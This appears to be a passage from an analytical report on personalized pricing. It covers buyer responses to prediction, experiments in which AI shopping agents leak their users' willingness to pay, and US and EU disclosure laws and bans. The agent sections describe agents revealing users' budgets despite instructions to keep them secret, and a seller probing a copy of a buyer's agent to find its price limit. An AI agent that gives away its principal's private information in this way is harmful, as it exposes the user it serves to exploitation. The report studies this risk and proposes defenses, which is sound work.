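The lack of proof that other sellers personalize their base prices is only weak evidence that they don't, because outsiders would have trouble detecting it. It does count against the claim that large companies routinely charge some customers much more than others for the same goods, because shoppers checking prices at the same time should be able to find those gaps, as they did at Instacart. But differences of 1% or 2%, or coupons that arrive only by email, could remain hidden for years.

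## How buyers respond to being predicted

A buyer who doesn't know that a seller has predicted her behavior can respond only to the price, but one who suspects it may choose differently, hide the behavior the prediction is based on, or have a shopping agent deal with the seller. Any of these could make the prediction less accurate or reduce what the seller earns from it, but each can also cost the buyer money.

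### Leaving a dollar behind

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how 1,305 people responded to predictions in four online studies. In three of the studies, participants played a small version of Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants were told that an AI system had already predicted their choice and put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take Box B alone. Others were told that a random device had determined what was in Box B. The table shows how many people took Box B alone in the first two studies.

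| Study | Random device | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second study, no contact with the system beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second study, after using the system | 15.3% | 42.0% |

Across both studies, mentioning AI raised the share of people who left the dollar from 18% to 43%. The odds of leaving it, meaning the number of people who left it divided by the number who didn't, rose by a factor of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

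The AI had not predicted anything. In the first study, for example, the software put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group. Since the contents of Box B didn't depend on the choice, each of the 43% who left the dollar in Box A lost $1, an average of 43 cents per participant. Naito and Shirado calculate that this reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, because the same 43 cents is 10.7% of the $4 available if Box B was always full and 42.9% of the $1 available if it was always empty. If a real predictor had been right more than two-thirds of the time, the people who left the dollar would have earned more on average than those who took it.

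But most participants didn't seem to think the AI was that good. In the second study, people who had just chosen estimated that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for the random device. At 62% accuracy, Box B alone is worth $1.86 on average and both boxes are worth $2.14, so even an evidential reasoner should take both. Some participants must have had more confidence in the AI than the average, but this doesn't explain who took only Box B, because their estimates were similar to those of people who took both.

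Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in what they call internal coherence, a person's expectation that she will do what she anticipated doing. Someone with this expectation treats her choice as a sign of what the AI foresaw. A statistical model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential model and much better than a purely causal one. However, the researchers estimated coherence from the same choices it was supposed to explain, rather than measuring it directly.

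Some participants' explanations fit neither theory. One person assumed that the AI had detected their dislike of risk, so they took only Box B to do the opposite of what it predicted. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they earned nothing. Between 15% and 26% of people left the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, although everyone had passed a test on the rules. Confusion and a taste for gambling probably explain part of why people left the dollar in the AI groups too, but they don't explain why so many more people did so there.

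Some participants first had a short conversation with a chatbot, which began by asking about the last expensive thing they had bought and ended, as the researchers had instructed, by telling them that it now knew what they would do. These participants were not clearly more likely to leave the dollar than people who had only read that an AI was involved. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were somewhat more likely to leave it, so ignorance of the technology doesn't obviously explain the choice.

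### The free data coupon

The third study gave 303 people hypothetical scenarios, one of which resembles a commercial offer. A phone company gives a cheaper plan to customers whom its AI system expects to use little data. The system made its predictions last week, but customers won't learn which plan they have until the next billing cycle. Today the company offers the customer a coupon for 5 GB of free data. Claiming the coupon corresponds to taking both boxes instead of leaving the dollar.

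The other two situations concerned a job interview and freelance work. Across all three, people gave up the sure benefit 10.6% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had, though the size of the effect varied by situation. The larger effect for human experts suggests that people respond to a predictor's apparent authority rather than to something peculiar to AI.

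Unlike most shops, the phone company hides its terms until the customer has chosen, so the coupon could create a real Newcomb problem. But a customer who already knows how much data she uses learns little about her type from claiming the coupon. If she declines it, she loses 5 GB and her plan stays the same. In the story, the company has already settled this year's plans, but she might still decline for an ordinary reason, such as to look like a light user next year.

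A company could benefit from this response even if it couldn't predict what customers would choose. If it told customers that an AI had already chosen who would get a cheaper plan, some would give up free data that the company would otherwise have to supply. The experiment doesn't show that companies do this, and its hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what people would do with their own phone plans.

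Some people stopped taking only Box B after repeatedly finding it empty. In the fourth study, 201 people chose five times whether to take only Box B or both boxes, and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the proportion who did so stayed about the same. For the other half, it always predicted that they would take both, so Box B was always empty. The proportion of this group who took only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round, still twice the 15.3% recorded with the random device in the second study.

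Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI's influence can persist after repeated failures. But in this group the AI failed only when someone left the dollar. A person who took both boxes and found Box B empty had seen the AI predict correctly, which gave them some reason to leave the dollar in the next round. Part of the remaining effect may therefore come from the AI's correct predictions.

As more people learned to take both boxes, the accuracy of the AI's fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% across both groups. The same could happen in a shop if a seller assumes that a customer will pay full price and never offers her a discount. She may learn to stop waiting for one, and the seller's records will then match its assumption, even if a discount would once have changed what she did.

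### Defying a prediction

None of these participants knew the AI's prediction when they chose. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, showed people real predictions about themselves. The 754 participants played the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Each had points worth £2 to divide. A program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age and income to predict whether a participant would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

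The program in Gorny and colleagues' study was right 61.7% of the time, which they told participants was 85% better than a random guess. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so a program that always predicted that range would have been right more often.

People who saw their prediction gave an average of 31.5% of the money, compared with 35.8% for those who didn't. The researchers had expected that seeing a prediction would cause reactance, an urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom, and so push people out of the predicted range. Overall, it had no significant effect of this kind. In a further analysis of people who scored above average on a reactance questionnaire, those who saw a prediction gave, on average, about 3.8 percentage points less than the bottom of their predicted range.

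The predictions may not have caused the fall in giving. Some participants heard that a human expert had found the program unhelpful and had therefore decided not to show them a prediction. They gave about 6.7 percentage points less than people who heard only that they wouldn't receive one. Resentment at someone else's decision may have mattered as much as the prediction.

Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. People who were told that the test was moderately or highly accurate went against its predictions more often than those who were told it was inaccurate. They had no money at stake, so they lost nothing by defying the test. To prove a seller wrong, shoppers would usually have to give up something they wanted. Still, a seller has good reason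 not to tell customers that it expects them to buy, since some might refuse out of irritation and others might realize that they could have had a discount.

### Hiding from a seller that remembers

Buyers can also act before a seller predicts their behavior. Acquisti and Varian observe that few people would change their postcode to get a cheaper book online, but many might delete a cookie or put off a purchase. In *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman list other ways to avoid recognition, such as using a temporary email address, renting a postal box or paying with a gift card bought for cash.

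Conitzer and colleagues model a single seller that can recognize its past customers but can't promise in advance how it will use what it learns. Suppose 100 customers value a good at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each wants one unit on each of two visits. The good costs nothing to supply, and customers care almost as much about the second visit as the first. In the model, customers foresee how the seller will set its prices. The last row of the table shows what would happen if none of them did.

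| Customers | First price | Second price for recognized customers | Second price for everyone else | Seller's revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ahead and can hide for free | $5 | Nobody is recognized | $5 | $500 | $250 |
| Look ahead and can't hide | $3 | $6 | $3 | $450 | $325 |
| Don't look ahead and can't hide | $5.71 | $5.71 | $2.86 | $571 | $224 |

In the second row, a customer who buys on the first visit reveals that she values the good highly, so she will have to pay $6 next time. This makes customers reluctant to buy early. The seller has to cut its first price to $3 to persuade the 40 keenest to buy then, and it never recovers what it loses on the first visit.

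In the first row, where hiding is free, every customer who buys on the first visit hides, because recognized customers never pay less than anonymous ones. But the anonymous group then includes people who would pay $8 or $9, so the seller charges that group $5 instead of $3. Customers who value the good at between $3 and $5 no longer buy it. Each customer hides to save money, but as a group they end up worse off than if none of them could hide. The seller does as well as it would by promising to ignore past purchases, a promise customers would otherwise have no reason to believe.

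Hiding can thus prevent personalized pricing without lowering what people pay. Conitzer and colleagues find that making it more costly to hide can help customers, up to a point. The version published in 2012, *Hide and Seek*, reaches the same conclusion. The result depends on customers looking ahead and having only one seller to buy from. If there were a competing seller, customers could avoid the $5 price without hiding.

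The seller gains from purchase records only in the last row, where customers don't realize that buying at $5.71 will affect what they pay later. Acquisti and Varian add that the seller can also gain when hiding is too costly. A single customer in the last row who did realize this could buy on the first visit, hide, and pay $2.86 on the second visit instead of $5.71. Hiding works best when hardly anyone else does it, because the anonymous price stays low.

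She would have to compare that saving of $2.85 with the trouble of hiding. Dengler and Pruefer (2021) note that buyers may want to conceal their willingness to pay from a seller that could otherwise take their whole surplus, but that doing so has drawbacks. One is losing things that a seller provides only to customers it knows. Acquisti and Varian describe online shops that offered discounts to new customers and faster checkout to returning ones, so a returning customer could choose between a lower price and less typing. In British supermarkets, a shopper who protected her data by refusing to join a loyalty program would have paid more right away to avoid a higher personalized price that might never come.

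### Pretending to be less keen

A customer who can't hide may still be able to mislead the seller. At the home decor retailer that tested personalized coupons, people who kept returning to their shopping carts without buying tended to get larger discounts. A customer who knew this could leave a lamp in her cart for a few days even though she was ready to pay full price. But the lamp might sell out, or the retailer might send her the same coupon as before.

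Pretending works only if buyers know which behavior matters. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) assumes they do and models how much they gain by pretending.

In the model, a seller sees how often two friends discuss a new product online. Friends who value it equally enjoy talking about it, while friends who disagree about its value avoid the subject. Suppose each friend is equally likely to value the product at $10 or $5. The seller offers it to the first friend for $10. When he buys, the seller infers that the second friend would also pay $10 if the two had talked a lot, but only $5 if they had hardly talked.

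Without the social data, the seller earns $10 on average from each pair of friends. If it uses the data secretly, it earns $12.50, a 25% gain that is the largest possible in the model.

If the friends know about the practice, two who both value the product at $10 have a reason to keep quiet about it so that they seem to disagree. In the model, if talking to a like-minded friend is worth $1 to each of them, each will keep quiet 29% of the time. The seller knows this, so it no longer relies completely on what it sees and sometimes charges $5 to both members of a pair who talk a lot. Its average revenue falls from $12.50 to about $11.88, so it keeps most of the gain. Lin and colleagues prove that buyers' awareness never reduces the seller's revenue by more than 8.3%.

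Only the keener buyers pretend, because someone who values the product at $5 gets no surplus at any price the seller would charge. The keener buyers can still end up worse off than if they had never heard of the practice. Each would like to go quiet while the other keeps talking, but both may go quiet and lose the pleasure of the conversation. They end up worse off when the price difference is too small to make up for a friend's silence.

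Refusing to buy is a more powerful response than pretending. In the earlier example based on Acquisti and Varian's model, the shop lost both sales and information when customers refused a high first price, whereas friends who stop discussing a product only make the seller's information less reliable. In both models, the seller understands exactly how its customers will respond. Neither model measures how often real shoppers respond in these ways, and customers who don't know that a shop remembers them have no reason to do so.

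### Agents that shop in character

A shopping agent could do much of this work for the buyer, including delaying a purchase, comparing dozens of sellers and clearing cookies. Alavi and Nozari note in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) that the major AI companies have recently introduced such agents for consumers.

But an agent needs to know something about its user to shop well, and a seller may be able to work out what the agent knows. Alavi and Nozari tested this with simulated purchases of wireless headphones. One AI agent played the buyer and another played a shop assistant selling five headphone models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. They exchanged messages for up to four turns. A third agent, which had no price list, then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. All three agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

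In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a short description of its user and no budget. Alavi and Nozari wrote six descriptions and assigned each a willingness to pay. In the other half, the agent had a maximum budget and strict instructions to keep it secret, but no description.

| Assigned willingness to pay | User described to the agent | Average estimate from description | Average estimate with secret budget |
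|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Graduate student on a very tight budget | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | Recent graduate in a first job | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | Young marketing professional | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | Consultant who travels often | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | Music enthusiast with a stable career | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | Audiophile with expensive equipment | $510 | $222 |

Each extra dollar of assigned willingness to pay raised the estimate by an average of $1.00 when the agents had descriptions, but by only 21 cents when they had secret budgets. The estimates were off by an average of $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets.

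Alavi and Nozari attribute this to role coherence, meaning that an agent behaves like the person it represents. The student's agent asked whether better noise cancellation was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical details and didn't object to a price of $399.99. Neither agent broke an instruction or stated a budget.

Two tests suggest that the information came from how the agents shopped and not just from a few revealing words. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions without financial language, each extra dollar still raised the estimate by 85 cents. When they instead removed signs of the user's job, hobbies and finances from the original conversations, the figure was 93 cents. When they removed the prices, the third agent still ranked the six types of buyer correctly, but it estimated that the audiophile would pay $1,390.

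### How much a seller could learn from an agent

The customers in this experiment, including the consultant who would pay $200 for headphones, were characters played by a model. The experiment shows that one copy of a model can recognize the kind of customer another copy is playing, and that its estimate of what such a customer would pay is close to the researchers' own. Real graduate students differ in how much they would pay, so a seller who knows that someone is a student still doesn't know how much she in particular would pay.

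Even among the invented characters, the estimates varied with the description. Alavi and Nozari wrote three descriptions of someone who would pay $300. The average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for the music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer.

A seller that charged the estimated amounts would also lose many sales. In all six rows of the table, the average estimate based on the description was more than the buyer would pay. The student would refuse to pay $88, and the consultant $260. No seller in the experiment used the estimates to set a price, but a real seller would have to charge less than its estimate.

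The experiment may understate what a determined seller could learn. The shop assistant had instructions to be honest, not to push expensive products and not to ask about the budget unless the buyer mentioned it. A real seller's agent could quote a high price first to see how the buyer's agent reacted. An agent with access to its user's email and shopping accounts might also have much more to reveal than a short description.

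Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions to an agent can't solve the problem, because the leak comes from the same behavior that makes the agent helpful. This is plausible, but they never gave an agent with a description the most obvious instruction, which is to ask the same questions and react to prices in the same way whoever its user is. The two main groups differed both in what the agents knew and in whether they were told to keep a secret, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

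They propose three other defenses. An intermediary could turn the description into a general request before the seller's agent sees it. The buyer's agent could present a different persona in each session. Or a service could pool many buyers so that the seller can't link a conversation to one person. All three would make it harder for the buyer's agent to find what she wants. A buyer who cares about only a few features could protect herself more simply by having her agent read listed prices and specifications without talking to the seller.

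The experiment also had no human shoppers for comparison. A student who asks a shop assistant whether an upgrade is worth $40 reveals the same information as her agent would. Using an agent may make the most difference for people who now buy online without talking to anyone, because a conversation between agents would give sellers evidence that a visit to a web page doesn't.

### Whether an agent can hold out for a lower price

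A software agent might help its user more by refusing high prices than by hiding what the user would pay. The subscriber who valued a service at $20 did better if the company knew in advance that he would refuse $15, but he had trouble committing to refuse, because buying at $15 would still be worthwhile once he saw the price. Software could refuse for him, because it can be set to reject any price above a fixed limit.

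Suppose a pair of headphones costs a shop $100 to supply and is worth $200 to a buyer. If the shop works out roughly what she would pay, it might charge $180, leaving her with $20 of surplus. But if it knows that the agent buying for her will never pay more than $120, it earns $20 by selling at that price and nothing by asking for more. Her surplus is then $80.

This requires the shop to know the limit before it sets the price, so she can't keep it secret. The limit must also be lower than what the headphones are worth to her, because a shop that knows her limit is $200 can charge her $200. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, the agents with secret budgets had budgets equal to their willingness to pay, so secrecy was the right instruction for them.

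The shop also has to believe that the limit is real. Any agent can say it won't pay more than $120, and if they all say so, the shop learns nothing from the claim. The limit also isn't binding if the agent can ask its user to approve a higher price, because a shop that expects her to approve $180 will quote $180. A payment card that rejects any charge above $120 would be more convincing than an instruction to a language model, as long as she couldn't raise the card's limit in a few seconds.

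Research on bargaining agents gives some reason to doubt that instructions alone would work. Alavi and Nozari report that a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which AI agents negotiated consumer purchases with each other, found large differences in skill between agents and some overspending. They add that earlier research suggests agents often fail to keep a budget secret when told to. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. Their own experiment doesn't settle whether a firm limit lowers the price, because they measured what a seller could infer, not what buyers paid.

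Refusing can also backfire. If the shop charges everyone $150, an agent with a limit of $120 walks away from a purchase that would have given its user $50 of surplus. A shop with thousands of customers may have more reason to hold its price than any one customer has to refuse it, since lowering it for one agent would encourage others to set the same limit. A company whose agents shop for millions of people might have more bargaining power, because it could bar them from paying personalized prices above a listed price, and a shop that ignored this would lose a large share of its customers at once.

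A seller that could run a copy of a buyer's agent would know whether the agent's price limit was genuine. This would help a user whose agent really refuses high prices, because the seller would have no reason to quote them, but it would hurt a user whose agent is bluffing. The seller could raise the price in the simulation until the agent refused, then charge the user just below that price.

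## Rules that make sellers disclose personalized prices

Most of these responses require buyers to know that a seller has predicted their behavior, and sellers have little reason to tell them. Disclosure rules let sellers personalize prices as long as they inform the buyer. Supporters hope buyers will then compare prices, guard their data or shop elsewhere, while sellers go on offering discounts. New York and the European Union have such rules, and the FTC has proposed a more detailed version under existing US law.

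### New York's eleven words

New York passed its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in May 2025 as part of the state budget. If a business uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price, it must print a fixed notice, in capitals, beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the act, reprints the full text. Personal data means any data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device, so the notice is the same whether the algorithm used a shopper's loyalty card number or her medical history.

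Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and she must first send the business a letter that gives it time to comply. If the business doesn't comply, a court can fine it up to $1,000 for each violation, without proof that anyone lost money. A business could therefore leave out the notice until it received a letter, then add it and pay nothing. The act doesn't specify whether each display of a price counts as a violation. If it does, a business that ignored the letter could be fined up to $10 million for 10,000 displays.

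The act exempts insurers, many financial institutions, and ride fares that use location data only to calculate distance and time. It also exempts offers to existing subscribers that are below their contract price. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defends these exceptions on the grounds that other laws already regulate insurers and banks, and that subscribers gain little from a notice attached to a price cut.

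As a result, the act would not apply to several of the clearest cases of predictive pricing. British insurers' higher prices for loyal customers would be exempt. So would ZipRecruiter's personalized prices, because the act protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use. If a subscriber's contract price is $15 and the company offers him $10 because it expects him to cancel at $15, he would see no notice either.

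The act also covers only prices. The attorney general's brief cites the travel site Orbitz as having charged Mac users more for hotel rooms, but Orbitz had instead steered them toward more expensive hotels. A site that uses personal data only to rank its search results, and not to set prices, would not have to display the notice.

When sellers use coupons, the notice may reach the wrong people. Suppose the seller with five buyers sets a list price of $10 and sends coupons to the four who would not pay that much. Those four would see the notice beside their discounted prices. The fifth pays $10 because the algorithm predicted that he would, but the seller could argue that it set the list price without his data and so owes him no notice.

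### The free-speech challenge

The act was due to take effect on July 8, 2025, but the National Retail Federation sued on July 2. It argued that the notice violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. New York agreed not to enforce the act while the trial court considered the case, and Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on October 8. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* told businesses the next day that they had to comply, but MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law* says the act took effect on November 10.

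Rakoff applied a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. Under this test, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as informing consumers, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The retailers argue that the notice misleads people even though it is literally true. Shoppers may imagine that a store has used their income or health records to raise the price, when it has only given them a discount on something they left in an online cart. Rakoff called such claims about shoppers' reactions "entirely speculative". He compared the notice to the calorie counts that New York City requires on some menus, which restaurants also didn't want to display. He also pointed out that retailers can still explain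 the benefits of their pricing.

The National Retail Federation argues on appeal that a judge shouldn't decide how shoppers understand a notice before anyone has gathered evidence, and that the federation could supply consumer surveys. The New York Attorney General answers that nobody has carried out these surveys and that the retailers never asked to amend their complaint. The retailers reasonably point out that people can misunderstand a true statement, and only evidence from shoppers can show whether they do.

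Their evidence that the pricing itself is harmless is weaker. They cite studies of airlines and restaurant deliveries in which algorithms benefited consumers on average, but both titles refer to dynamic pricing. A seller that uses dynamic pricing without personal data doesn't need to print the notice.

The retailers also want the act to exempt discounts. The attorney general objects that someone would then have to decide which prices are discounts. She cites the eggs that Instacart sold at five different prices, and asks which shoppers should see the notice. This is a real difficulty, because any price below the highest can look like a discount. But the example may not fit New York's act, which probably wouldn't require a notice for any of the five prices if Instacart assigned them at random and without personal data, as it says.

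The appeal is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. EPIC (2026) has filed a brief supporting the act, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has filed one against it. The Chamber's web page *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the case as pending.

Another ruling suggests that disclosure rules are easier to defend in court than restrictions. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, describes a September 2026 decision that temporarily blocked part of a New York law on rent-setting software. The law barred landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". Judge Valerie Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than the one Rakoff used. She called the decision a close call. New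 York's legislature has also passed a bill to ban some personalized pricing, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*, and that ban could face the same test.

### The European duty and the FTC's draft

Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers, before they are bound by a contract, if the price was personalized by automated decision-making. This duty comes from a 2019 amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive. It doesn't cover prices that change only with demand. The directive also excludes most passenger transport, so the duty doesn't apply to airline tickets or taxi rides, two of the products that worry American critics most.

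The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 19, 2026) would require more detail from sellers where consumers reasonably expect that a price won't depend on their personal data. A seller should disclose that it has personalized the price, the basis on which it did so, and the types of data it used. Telling a customer that he has a "specially selected" price would probably not be enough. The seller could instead say that it estimated his willingness to pay from his earlier purchases through the same account.

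| | New York | European Union | FTC draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller must disclose | That an algorithm used personal data to set the price | That automated decision-making personalized the price | That the price is personalized, on what basis, and from what types of data |
| Main gaps | Insurance, business buyers, some subscription offers | Most passenger transport, purchases in shops | Markets where people expect personal prices |
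| Legal force | Fines of up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning | Binding; national authorities enforce it | Not binding |

The FTC bases its draft on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A seller may deceive people by letting them believe that everyone sees the same price, or that a higher price is a reward for loyalty. A hidden personalized price may also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC argues that sellers can provide any benefits of personalized pricing without hiding it.

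The draft gives hypothetical examples of prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. A grocer charges more for milk because several children live in the customer's home. A ride-hailing company charges more because the customer's phone has no rival apps. A shop charges more for a security camera because court records show that the buyer was recently a crime victim.

Few companies would want to print reasons like these beside a price, so a detailed disclosure rule might stop the most embarrassing forms of personalized pricing even if shoppers never read the notices. New York's general wording deters less, because a seller with a shameful reason can use the same notice as one with an innocent reason.

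Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban all personalized pricing. The FTC declines in a footnote to say whether some personalized prices are unfair even when the seller fully discloses them. So a hotel that charged a mourner more and openly explained why could not be sure whether the FTC would object.

The duty to disclose could also weaken as personalized pricing spreads. If shoppers came to assume that every online price depends on their data, the FTC would find it harder to show that a seller deceived them by staying silent, though it might still be able to show that the price was unfair.

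FTC commissioners approved the request for comments 2–0, and Consumer Reports called it encouraging. The FTC extended the comment deadline to September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). It does not appear to have published a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency intends to apply the law, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing rule.

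### What a buyer can do with a notice

A buyer who knows that a price is personalized can compare it with what other people pay, delete cookies, browse privately or go to another shop. A disclosure notice is most useful if it changes what she expects to find elsewhere. Suppose she values the time it takes to check a second shop at $1, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it sells the same item for $4 less. The expected saving is 40 cents, so she doesn't check. If a notice raises her estimate to 40%, the expected saving is $1.60 and checking becomes worthwhile.

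New York's notice doesn't tell a shopper whether she is paying more or less than other people. If most shops use personal data to give discounts, a notice could be a sign that her price is lower than usual. None of the three rules requires a seller to show what others pay, or what it would have charged her without the data. That information would make a notice more useful, although sellers and regulators would have to agree on which price to show.

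A notice adds little for some purchases. Truth on the Market points out that someone buying milk will probably see the price first and may know several nearby stores that sell the same milk.

The case for disclosure is stronger when buying something now will raise the price later. In the model by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, customers as a group did better if they foresaw the increase, whether or not they could hide their purchases. New York's notice doesn't mention later prices. The FTC's example tells the customer that his earlier purchases affected the estimate, which would give him a better chance of working out that buying now will raise the price later.

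Sellers may stop offering a discount if disclosing that it is personalized puts off too many customers. The pharmacy's $2 coupon raised an occasional customer's chance of buying a $10 product from 20% to 35%. If a notice beside the coupon reduced that chance to less than 25%, by deterring more than 10 of every 35 customers who would otherwise have used the coupon, the pharmacy would do better not to send the coupon.

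### Experiments with notices

In the most relevant experiment, disclosure notices had little effect on shoppers. *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, an OECD working paper, describes laboratory tests in Ireland and Chile. Participants first did a task that revealed information that might relate to how much they were willing to pay. They then shopped in a simulated online store, where some of their purchases were real. ESRI, the Irish research institute that ran the tests, says participants could choose between two retailers selling equivalent items on separate browser tabs.

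The notices had only limited effects on people's ability to identify and understand personalized pricing, and the researchers could not confirm a significant effect on what people bought. Comparing prices was very easy because the other retailer was one click away. A similar notice might have even less effect in ordinary shopping, where seeing a second price may require a new app or account.

ESRI's *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (2021) goes further than the working paper and concludes that the notices failed to protect people from paying more. The working paper's more cautious wording is better, because a small effect may have gone undetected. The result also doesn't show what would happen if shoppers saw the same notice for years, or if journalists and competitors used it to find out which companies personalize prices.

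Participants ignored the notices even though, in a questionnaire, they rated personalized pricing as unfair on average and thought it should be illegal. People can evidently dislike a practice without noticing it or changing what they buy. The FTC cites research by Anna Priester and colleagues in which people judged prices based on individual data to be less fair than prices for broader groups.

Van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues (2020) tested different ways for a business to disclose that it used customers' behavior to set prices. Some wordings changed people's intention to buy, and one that appealed more to their self-interest increased it. A seller free to choose its own words could therefore turn a warning into an advertisement, for example by writing "We used your shopping history to find a price for you." New York prevents this by fixing the wording, although a seller can still add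 a cheerful message of its own.

These findings pose problems for both sides of the New York case. If notices rarely change what people buy, they do little to protect consumers, but retailers lose few sales. If the wording affects people's intentions, the retailers' predictions about shoppers' reactions are less speculative than Rakoff thought. Neither experiment tested New York's exact notice. Researchers could study its effects by comparing prices and sales in New York with those in nearby states before and after November 2025.

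### Whether a notice strengthens belief in the predictor

A notice might also make buyers think that a seller knows more about them than it does. Many of Naito and Shirado's participants gave up a sure dollar after reading that an AI had predicted their choice, although it had predicted nothing. New York's notice tells people that an algorithm has used their data, but not how well the algorithm works. A shop that adjusts a price using only a customer's delivery address must print the same words as one with a detailed model of her behavior.

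Shoppers may not react like the participants, who didn't know what was in the second box. A shopper sees the notice and the price together, so she learns nothing more about the price from her decision. If the notice affects her, it will probably be in another way. She might accept a high price because she assumes the algorithm has correctly estimated what she can afford, or refuse a fair one to prove it wrong.

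The risk of a Newcomb-like response is greater when the terms are still hidden, as in the phone company's offer of free data. Even an honest notice could lead some customers to turn down the free data, no matter how poor the algorithm's predictions were.

Researchers could test this by showing shoppers the same offer with no notice, with New York's notice, or with a notice that also states how often the algorithm is right. If the third group behaved more like the first than the second, the effect would come from an exaggerated belief in the algorithm, and a regulator could reduce it by requiring sellers to disclose the algorithm's accuracy. The regulator would also have to specify how to measure accuracy, since the overall rate can be misleading.

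## Bans on personal-data pricing and limits on exploiting weakness

A hotel that obeyed a disclosure rule could still charge a mourner more, as long as it told her so. Several American states and cities go further and forbid sellers to use personal data to set certain prices, whatever the customer's circumstances. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has instead proposed banning personalized prices that harm children and vulnerable people.

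### State and city bans

Two sources describe most of the American measures: *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide to the state rules by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and Smalley's (2026) *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

| Place | Whose prices the ban covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food stores and food delivery services | In force since October 1, 2026 |
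| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | Starts July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Sellers of groceries and household supplies | Starts August 1, 2027 |
| Seattle | Similar to New York City's | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | Council passed it 44–5 on November 12 |
| New York State | Sellers of nearly all consumer goods and services | With the governor until December 31 |

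Maryland's law is the narrowest. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) applies to delivery services and to stores of at least 15,000 square feet. These businesses may not use a customer's personal data to charge that customer a higher price for food that the state doesn't tax (roughly, groceries but not ready-to-eat meals). The act's term for this is "dynamic pricing", which usually means prices that change for everyone. The businesses also may not use data on legally protected characteristics, such as race or religion, to deny someone an advantage that other customers get.

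The act sets no baseline for deciding whether a price is "higher." In EPIC's example, a store raises the price of cereal from $5 to $9 and then gives every customer a different discount. The store could argue that nobody paid more than the list price. The act also exempts promotional offers, loyalty benefits, subscription prices and offers meant to keep existing customers. According to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026), a store may charge a higher personalized price if the customer consents.

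Maryland's legislators removed wording that would have covered prices for a "group of consumers", as Greenberg Traurig points out. Many of the tools the FTC staff examined set prices for groups. A grocer that charged more to everyone it classified as unlikely to compare prices could therefore argue that it hadn't targeted any individual.

New Jersey's law avoids some of these gaps. It covers prices for groups as well as individuals, and extends to cleaning products, health and beauty products, and pet food. Sellers can still offer discounts if they publish the criteria and apply them uniformly. Victims might be able to recover three times their losses under the state's consumer fraud law.

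Connecticut bans retailers and delivery services from setting customized prices using personal data collected through technology, but exempts some discounts, including offers to win new customers or keep existing ones. Other businesses may set such prices online, but they must generally display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" unless the price is discounted or is a genuine market price. New York's current notice does not state that the data raised the price.

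MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* reported in May 2026 that both chambers of Colorado's legislature had passed a ban covering all retailers and that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Neither Greenberg Traurig nor Smalley lists Colorado among the states with a ban, so the bill doesn't appear to have become law.

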